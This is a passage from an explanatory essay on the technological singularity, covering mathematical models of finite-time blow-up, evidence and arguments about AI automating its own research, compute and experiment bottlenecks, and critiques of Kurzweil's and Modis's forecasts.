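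Yakovenko checks for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. The data from 1700 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which would reach zero in 2030, but the points after 2000 bend away from it. The data only loosely determine the year of the singularity, however. With data up to 2000, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found a reasonable hyperbola for each.

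Yakovenko then replaces the singularity with a rounded peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This prediction deserves as much suspicion as the original, since there are already about 8.3 billion people by some counts, and the United Nations expects growth to continue until 2084. He more usefully suggests that hyperbolic growth had to end because the time the population needed to grow substantially, which had been shrinking for centuries, could not shrink far below the length of a human life.

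### Ord's conditions for a singularity

Ord's paper makes a similar idea precise for AI. He begins by dropping the assumption that the speed of growth is a power of A and lets it be any positive function, f(A). A small climb of size dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the length of the whole ascent:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

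If this total is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For the first example, where f(A) is 0.1A², the total is ten years. For exponential growth, the total is infinite, because every doubling takes the same time and the doublings never end.

Some functions rise faster than A and still fail the condition. Ord's main example is f(A) = A log A. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so A squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. This growth is super-exponential because it eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date. Ord thinks it could happen if A is the number of AI systems doing research and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because the systems learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil also preferred this curve to a hyperbola.

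On its own, the example is a curiosity, because raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, and any small obstacle to research could push growth back below exponential. But the equations so far have all assumed that each improvement immediately speeds up the next. In AI research, a better system can't help build its successor until it is finished. Ord calls the length of one feedback cycle the generation time, by analogy with the age at which parents have children. He argues that growth is normally super-exponential but never infinite once the equations include this delay.

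If every round takes a year, only a finite number of rounds have finished by any given date. Each has added a finite amount, however large, so A is finite. In the example with r equal to 2, if the feedback acts once a year, A gains 0.1A² each year. At year 10, when the smooth version is infinite, A is only about 6. It then grows very quickly, to about 400 by year 14 and 26 million by year 16, but it never becomes infinite. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, because A grows no faster than it would if every round took the minimum time.

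If the rounds can shorten without limit, a singularity is possible again. Ord proves that there is one exactly when two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that all of them, added together, come to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote about infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds, added together, exceed every finite amount. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

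Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the rounds become as short as you like, but their total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, still grows without limit. There is then no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by an enormous and rising factor. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and gains of just 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on are enough to take A to infinity.

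Ord's theorem requires only that the improvements not fade too quickly, and its requirement on time is harder to meet. Discussions of an intelligence explosion usually focus instead on how much each system improves on the last. A shrinking doubling time also doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. In the example with yearly rounds, A eventually doubles many times in a single round, so the doubling time falls towards zero even though a singularity is impossible. Rising growth rates are not enough either. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the next, and the pattern continued, it would outgrow every exponential without ever becoming infinite.

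A number can also go to infinity for a mundane reason. Ord's example is the average time between a machine's mistakes, which becomes infinite when the machine's reliability reaches 100 per cent. He thinks METR's measure of task length is somewhat like this, and an infinite score on it would mean perfect reliability at one kind of computer work.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, but he expects these to run out of improvements unless the underlying model changes too, and training a model takes months. How closely AI research could meet his conditions is a separate question, but it could still be dangerous without meeting them. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, people would have to deal with a decade of progress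 every year.

### Solomonoff's doublings

Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the engineering work that kept doubling the speed of computers. Each doubling would then double the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, by the end of which the computers' speed has doubled infinitely many times.

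A singularity does not require speed to double with each generation. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later found that one still follows if speed rises as the square of the number of generations. A rise only in proportion to that number is not enough, because the waits then shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, too slowly for their total to be finite.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip. A month is far too short for real chips, but it shows the effect. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would take about three weeks without the limit, but instead takes a month and finishes after 47.5 months. By month 48, when speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's version, the computers have doubled in speed six times and are 64 times as fast as at the start.

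From then on, growth is an ordinary exponential with a doubling every month. Speed still grows about 4,000-fold a year, and by month 60 the computers are some 260,000 times as fast as at the start. The two versions are identical for the first 46 months, so during that time nobody could have told from the speeds alone whether there was a floor, or where. To find out, they would have needed to know how chips are made.

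### How uncertain the date is, and how late anyone would notice

The models so far leave out chance, but discoveries come at irregular times. In October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues added chance to the equation in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their model, ideas arrive at random, more often as AI becomes more capable, and each one multiplies capability by the same factor. They set the exponent at 1.39 and the initial doubling time at roughly 4.5 months. Without chance, capability would then become infinite after 16.65 months. They stress that these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

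In this model, randomness affects when the singularity happens, but not whether it does. The timing varies more when progress comes from a few big ideas, because a long wait for one of them can delay the whole process. With many small ideas, the good and bad luck nearly cancels out.

They also asked how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either for the other. They made the task easy by assuming that the observer sees every idea arrive, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it were happening.

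| Each idea multiplies capability by | Average time to infinity (months) | Range covering 90% of cases | Ideas needed to detect acceleration | Average time of detection (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

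When each idea doubles capability, the observer can be confident only after about 17 months, with less than two months left on average. When ideas are smaller, the observer can be confident much earlier because there are more of them to count. Real observers would have messier data, since they see papers and product releases and have to guess which ones matter. But they might also know things the model leaves out, such as how much of the research the machines are doing.

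As the singularity approaches, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks in months but stays the same as a fraction of the time remaining. The best guide is therefore the current doubling time. If each idea doubles capability, the average time left is always about 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling. A countermeasure that takes a year to put in place would have to start while that wait is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. In the model the wait is 4.5 months at the outset, so a year is already too long for that level of confidence before anyone has seen a sign of trouble.

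All of this assumes a known exponent. Li and colleagues also tried a range of exponents based on published estimates, which gave a singularity in about three cases out of four. In those cases, the typical wait was about 17 months, but 15 per cent took more than five years. The average wait was infinite, because exponents barely above 1 produce a singularity that is certain but may be centuries away.

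The dates also depend on the assumption that each idea helps with the next one immediately. When Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between finding an idea and using it, the singularity disappeared, as one would expect from Ord's argument. With a three-month delay, capability eventually squares about every six months, which would be fast enough to overwhelm any institution that takes a year to respond.

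### Cities that have to innovate ever faster

Growth that follows an equation of this kind can also end in collapse. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, compared cities of different sizes in the United States, China and Europe. Larger cities needed less road surface and electrical cable per person, but wages, patents and serious crime rose faster than population, typically in proportion to population raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.3.

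They built a growth model on this pattern. A city has to spend part of what it produces on keeping its present inhabitants going, and can use the rest to add new ones. If N is the population and b is the exponent for what the city produces, then

dN/dt = pN^b − qN

where p reflects how productive the city is and q reflects the cost of upkeep. The first term is the equation from the start of this section with different letters. If b is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs everything and the city settles at a stable size. If b is above 1, there is a critical size. A city above it grows faster and faster towards a singularity, while a city below it cannot cover its upkeep and shrinks.

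Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a growing city will run short of resources before its population can become infinite. Its productivity then falls, which raises the critical size. If the critical size passes the actual population, growth turns into decline and finally collapse, with no change in the form of the equation. The city can escape through a major innovation, such as a new source of energy, which makes it more productive and starts a new round of growth. But the new round starts from a larger population, so the next singularity comes sooner, and the city needs innovations at ever shorter intervals to keep growing. With an exponent of 1.15, a city ten times as large has roughly 30 per cent less time before its singularity.

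The evidence for the scaling pattern is much better than the evidence for these cycles. The evidence offered for the cycles is New York's population since 1790, which shows successively shorter bursts of faster-than-exponential growth, with slowdowns between them. That is only one city, and bursts are easy to find in a bumpy curve. The collapse also depends on the assumption that resources run out before people adjust. World population did not behave that way, since families had fewer children long before the squeeze that von Foerster described.

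In Ord's model, a minimum time between rounds of improvement prevents a singularity, and growth settles down to a fast exponential. In Bettencourt's model, however, a city needs those rounds to keep getting shorter to avoid collapse. If there is a limit to how quickly people can invent and adopt a major innovation, a city that keeps growing will eventually need the next one sooner than anybody can supply it.

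## The argument that self-improving machines would cause runaway change

In Bettencourt's model, a city collapses when its people can't innovate fast enough. I. J. Good thought machines could take over the innovating. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

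Good wanted this to happen, and his paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten quotes in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Many later quotations end just before this condition.

"Unquestionably" was too strong, because total growth can be small even if every machine designs a better one. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, even an endless series of machines never gets more than about 21 per cent above the intelligence of the first.

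In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to close this gap. He argued in steps from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, then to superintelligence, which he pictured as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He was cautious about dates, allowing centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He also added "absent defeaters" throughout, meaning that disasters or deliberate choices could stop the process.

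Put together, the argument from self-improving machines to runaway change needs five premises:

1. Machines can do AI research as well as the people who do it now.
2. Better machines can make machines that are better still.
3. The returns to this research do not shrink so fast that progress fades.
4. Nothing else holds the loop back, such as a shortage of chips or a decision to stop.
5. A large lead in intelligence is enough to transform the world.

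### Whether machines can do AI research

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, the date Kurzweil predicted for the singularity. They said faster chips would not be enough, because somebody also had to write the software. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, writing it would take a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a "complexity brake" would slow this work. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more".

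Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Chalmers had made a similar point about evolution, which produced human intelligence without any understanding being involved. Allen's critics were right about this. Engineers built today's AI systems by training them on data, without a detailed theory of the brain, and still understand little of how those systems work internally. The complexity brake is more convincing as a general claim about diminishing returns, that research gets harder as it advances.

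There is now direct evidence about machines doing AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) bring much of it together in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite Anthropic's own figures, in which AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Li and colleagues report that AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August.

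These numbers measure activity more than discovery. An agent can run all day and find nothing, and writing code is easier to hand over to AI than deciding which code is worth writing. OpenAI itself noted that its computing power had grown over the same period and that people still had to steer the work. To measure automation in more detail, the research group Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

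AI can already complete a small research project. Chan and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The team argues in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that high scores on most benchmarks are a poor guide to research in general because those benchmarks are limited to narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Two case studies are limited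 evidence, but Chan and colleagues also found a weakness in more routine work. They report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Other results are more favourable to the machines. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that outperformed human experts on a problem in AI safety, and others that were better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every three months or so, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do projects that take an expert several months. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. On this evidence, machines in late 2026 were doing much of the engineering in AI research and less of the inventing, though it would be rash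 to assume that this division will last.

### Whether better machines make better ones

Building a machine as intelligent as its makers might not lead to a more intelligent one. Chalmers gives the example of emulating a human brain on a computer, where beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. His argument therefore depends on AI coming from what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He expected machine learning to be extendible, and so far it has been.

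To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability was enough to separate someone who designed a computer from someone who designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as if they were the same. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines.

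Chalmers can avoid that confusion with another version of his argument, which doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only some ability that lets a machine produce successors with more of the same ability, and he suggests programming. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines may have had no design ability. That is a good reply about the 1940s, but today's machines do have some. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. So the loop exists, but in a weak form.

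Machines could also speed up research because there could be so many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) per day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. It also doesn't establish how much faster 20 million researchers would make progress.

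### Diminishing returns

Economists describe research with the equation

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, some of their effort is wasted, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

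With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore falls whenever β is above zero. Automation changes this because better software also means more research labour. If AI does all the research, and the effective workforce grows in proportion to A, then L = kA for some constant k, and

dA/dt = δk^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation from the previous section with 1 + λ − β as the exponent, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β (that is, if λ/β is above 1). Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

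Thorstad doubts that self-improving machines would cause runaway change. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry had to make up for that fall to keep Moore's law going. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline, because it is caused by the problem and not by who is working on it.

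But the semiconductor figures fit the other side's case better. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew eighteen-fold, which is about four doublings, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of transistors. If the chips had done the research themselves, in proportion to their transistors, progress would have accelerated dramatically. However, the measure of effort also includes spending on equipment, and Chan and colleagues point out that the ratio is lower when only labour increases.

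For AI software the margin is much narrower. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of these areas, the 90 per cent range extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

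The value of λ looks suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as a reason to expect less than double. One likely cause is that computing power was growing at the same time, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from the chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this could bias the ratio upwards. Whitfill and Wu don't allow λ above 1 in their model. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the ratio would be 0.99, and growth would no longer accelerate. But a better estimate might also lower β, and other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's initial training, bias the ratio downwards. Ho and Whitfill say that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and call for experiments.

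The effective workforce may also not grow in proportion to A. Thorstad notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. With the average values of λ and β, progress accelerates only if the workforce grows by at least 65 per cent each time the software doubles in quality. Improvements in efficiency easily exceed this threshold, because halving the chips each copy needs doubles the number of copies that can run. Improvements in ability are harder to convert into numbers of researchers. They may add less than 65 per cent, or far more, because one genius may do what no number of mediocre researchers could.

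Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that lasts through many orders of magnitude, which is how he defines the singularity hypothesis. He is right that a few years of fast progress would not establish that hypothesis. But the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe requires much less growth, only eight or nine doublings of software quality, a rise of a few hundredfold. They also accept that λ/β must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Thorstad could therefore be right that growth will eventually slow, even if he is wrong about the next few years.

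### Chips, experiments and other bottlenecks

The research equation includes only labour, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If these tests are essential, millions of artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips and below 1 when that supply limits what extra labour can achieve. They used 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power the companies used per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages.

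The result depended on how they measured computing resources. When they used raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could largely replace chips. They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because those models keep growing and small tests may not show what will work at full scale. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

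More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit. They reduce the computing power a given experiment needs, but they also let companies train larger models, which require larger experiments. It would help more if researchers became better at predicting full-scale results from small tests. Artificial researchers might well manage that, but nobody has shown how much better they could get.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments per company in advance, and they admit that it could make the pessimistic estimate badly wrong. The optimistic estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when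 they calculated the price of computing differently.

Work that only people can do is another possible bottleneck. If AI did nine-tenths of a process instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. By the same arithmetic, if AI instantly did the 26 per cent of work in Anthropic's figures, research would speed up by about a third. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates improvements that make AI cheaper to run from those that let it take over tasks from people. Cheaper AI is a poor substitute for people in work that still needs them. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), similarly find that computing power for AI workers becomes less valuable to research if it grows much faster than the human workforce.

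A broader feedback loop might get around some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth can then become explosive even though some tasks are hard to automate, as long as AI takes over the rest quickly enough. But this loop includes hardware, and new chip factories take years to build.

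Some delays do not depend on how clever the researchers are. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly each generation can follow the last. Chan and colleagues also expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but in biology progress may have to wait for laboratory results.

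Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would decide not to go ahead. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would probably not prevent such AI, for fear that another country would build it first.

### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

Some forecasters expect the loop to take off very soon. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, as Whitfill and Wu note, projected that recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence by 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, returned to that date in a November 2026 forecast update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

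For that to happen, AI would have to keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or chips. Chan and colleagues, relying on Cunningham's work, judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached this threshold, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. Faster research at AI companies would not by itself show that they had crossed it, because a better tool can speed up research once without causing it to keep accelerating.

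The trend in task length points to a slightly later date, since on that trend AI would not be able to complete projects of several months until mid-2028. Both dates fall within Clark's forecast, which runs to the end of 2028.

### Whether a lead in intelligence transforms the world

Even an enormous improvement in AI research would matter little outside the laboratory unless other abilities improved with it. Chalmers considered it an open question how much an explosion in programming ability, for example, would also improve the ability to do science, win wars or make peace. He found a link to science more plausible than a link to happiness. But a machine that lacked some ability might still be able to design another machine that had it.

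Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who all worked on the study with Kirgis, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast institutions change than on what AI can do. The difference between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones also affects that pace, because much of the world's work is open-ended.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, illustrates part of this with a simulation in which artificial agents search for useful discoveries by choosing which ideas to test. More intelligent agents choose better, but each test takes the same time for every agent. In a digital setting, the highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps required slow official approval, its advantage fell to 2.8 times. When each test took a hundred times as long,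 as it might in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always chose the best available idea took nearly a hundred times as long to finish.

The simulation depends heavily on the assumption that a more intelligent agent can't invent a faster test, though human scientists have often done so. Still, much of the delay in introducing a new medicine comes from watching what happens to patients, and intelligence alone can't shorten that. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI superhuman in every field might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

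Their disagreement with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan is about which uses of AI need other people's cooperation. A hospital can't adopt a new treatment until regulators approve it and staff learn to use it, so institutions set the pace. A group that breaks into computer networks or develops a weapon in secret doesn't have to wait for society to adapt. Slow institutions would therefore delay many of AI's benefits without delaying all of its dangers. Chan and colleagues observe that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

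## The singularity as a promise of transcendence

An intelligence explosion could happen and turn out badly. Good hoped for one, while Vinge, who reasoned similarly, feared it might end in human extinction. The claim that runaway change will happen and the claim that people will welcome it need separate evidence. Many people have nevertheless treated them as a single promise of transcendence, or escape from the limits of biology. Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to combine these claims.

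Kurzweil (2005) was more careful about promising transcendence than his reputation suggests. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warned that it would also increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations. But in the same chapter he promised that people will control their own mortality and live as long as they want, though nearly all his evidence is about the speed of change.

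### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps people make the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises. Progress with any particular method follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and eventually levelling off. A new method then takes over and growth continues.

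Kurzweil's best example was the amount of computing that $1,000 would buy. He plotted 49 machines, starting with the tabulators of the 1890 American census, and found five successive computing technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years by the mid-1960s and about one year by 2001. Kurzweil preferred this doubly exponential growth to a hyperbola, so nothing in his theory ever becomes infinite. His singularity is a stretch of the curve so steep that it looks vertical to the people living through it.

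The weak step in Kurzweil's argument is the move from one method to the next. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. He argued that better tools, human ingenuity and changing markets would keep innovation going. These factors explain why people would look for a replacement, but not why they would find one before the old method stalled.

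Computing kept getting cheaper, as Kurzweil predicted, but his later figures don't show the growth accelerating. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling roughly every 16 months for about eighteen years, which is remarkable. But he had predicted that the doubling time would keep shrinking, and the formula in his 2001 essay implies a rise of well over 100,000-fold in the same period. The 2024 book describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

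### 2029, 2045 and the merger

In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can. He keeps that date in the new book, along with 2045 for the singularity.

Both dates depend heavily on hardware. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023, and as much as all human brains together by about 2049. If computing power doubles every year, even a thousandfold underestimate of the brain's capacity would delay the date by only ten years.

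Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware would not be enough without the right software. He favored copying the brain's design, eventually by sending robots the size of blood cells through its capillaries to scan it. Engineers instead trained machines on enormous amounts of text, though Kurzweil had also suggested having computers read the world's literature. His date of 2029 has held up better than his preferred method. Many people thought it absurdly early in 1999, but by November 2026 the AI Futures Project was forecasting an intelligence explosion two years before it.

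The singularity is supposed to merge people with AI, with tiny machines connecting their brains to virtual neurons in the cloud. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claim that by 2045 this will multiply human intelligence "a billion fold". In the 2024 book the date is the same, but the promised increase is much smaller, at millions of times the brain's computing power.

Most of the optimism rests on this merger. Kurzweil reasoned that if the new intelligence is part of humanity, it will continue human civilisation rather than replace it. He expected superhuman minds to act as "transcendent servants" to people who declined to be enhanced, using a trivial part of their power to do so. Nothing about the price of computing supports this expectation. Kurzweil's law predicts increasing "order", which he defined as how well information fits a purpose, and in evolution that purpose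 is survival. By this definition, order also increases when a virus evolves to spread more easily, so an increase in order need not benefit people.

### A chart that always points to the present

Kurzweil's longest-range chart covers turning points from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances along them represent equal multiples. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

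Anyone could produce such a line by choosing suitable events. Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He found the same trend with more scatter, which is good evidence that he had not chosen events to fit the line. But the lists are not fully independent. Two came from the physicist Theodore Modis, and all the compilers were modern people who knew the recent past in far more detail than the distant past. An encyclopaedia editor in 1800 would have included eighteenth-century events that nobody lists now.

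Kevin Kelly makes a more damaging objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argues that such a chart places the singularity at "now" whenever anyone draws it. Kurzweil's version stopped about thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the line continued to Drum's own day. This happens because the chart counts time backwards from the present. The wait between two past events can't be longer than the time from the first event to the present, so the waits have to shrink towards zero as the chart approaches the day someone drew it.

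Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and finding the singularity in that year. The dates in Modis's later work support Kelly. Farming and the first cities appeared 10,070 years before 2000, and the next milestone, writing and the wheel, came 46 per cent of the way from there to 2000. The milestone after that, classical thought, came 53 per cent of the way from writing to 2000. If the endpoint is 1800 instead, the two figures are 47 and 56 per cent. The older events fit either date about equally well. Only the most recent events could show which date fits better, and their importance is the hardest to judge.

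Kelly accepts that technology is accelerating, and his objection doesn't affect Kurzweil's date of 2045, which is based on computing power. But the chart is not evidence that the singularity is near.

### Modis and the missing milestones

Modis had combined lists like Kurzweil's into 28 milestones. Kurzweil used these milestones in his book, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argued that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that this was true of individual technologies, but the two disagreed about whether the whole succession of technologies also levels off.

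Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter wait means that the milestone added more complexity. He fitted the results with both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the growth rate of an S-curve. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), an update prompted by a symposium in September 2021, gives dates for the next five milestones.

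| Milestone | If growth is exponential | If growth follows an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis saw no new milestone comparable to the internet or nuclear energy in those twenty years and concluded that the S-curve was right. However, his exponential describes growth per milestone, not per year. On that curve, each wait between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so infinitely many would have happened by about 2022, which Kurzweil never predicted. The missing milestones are evidence against extending the straight line on the chart, but not against Kurzweil's claim about the price of computing.

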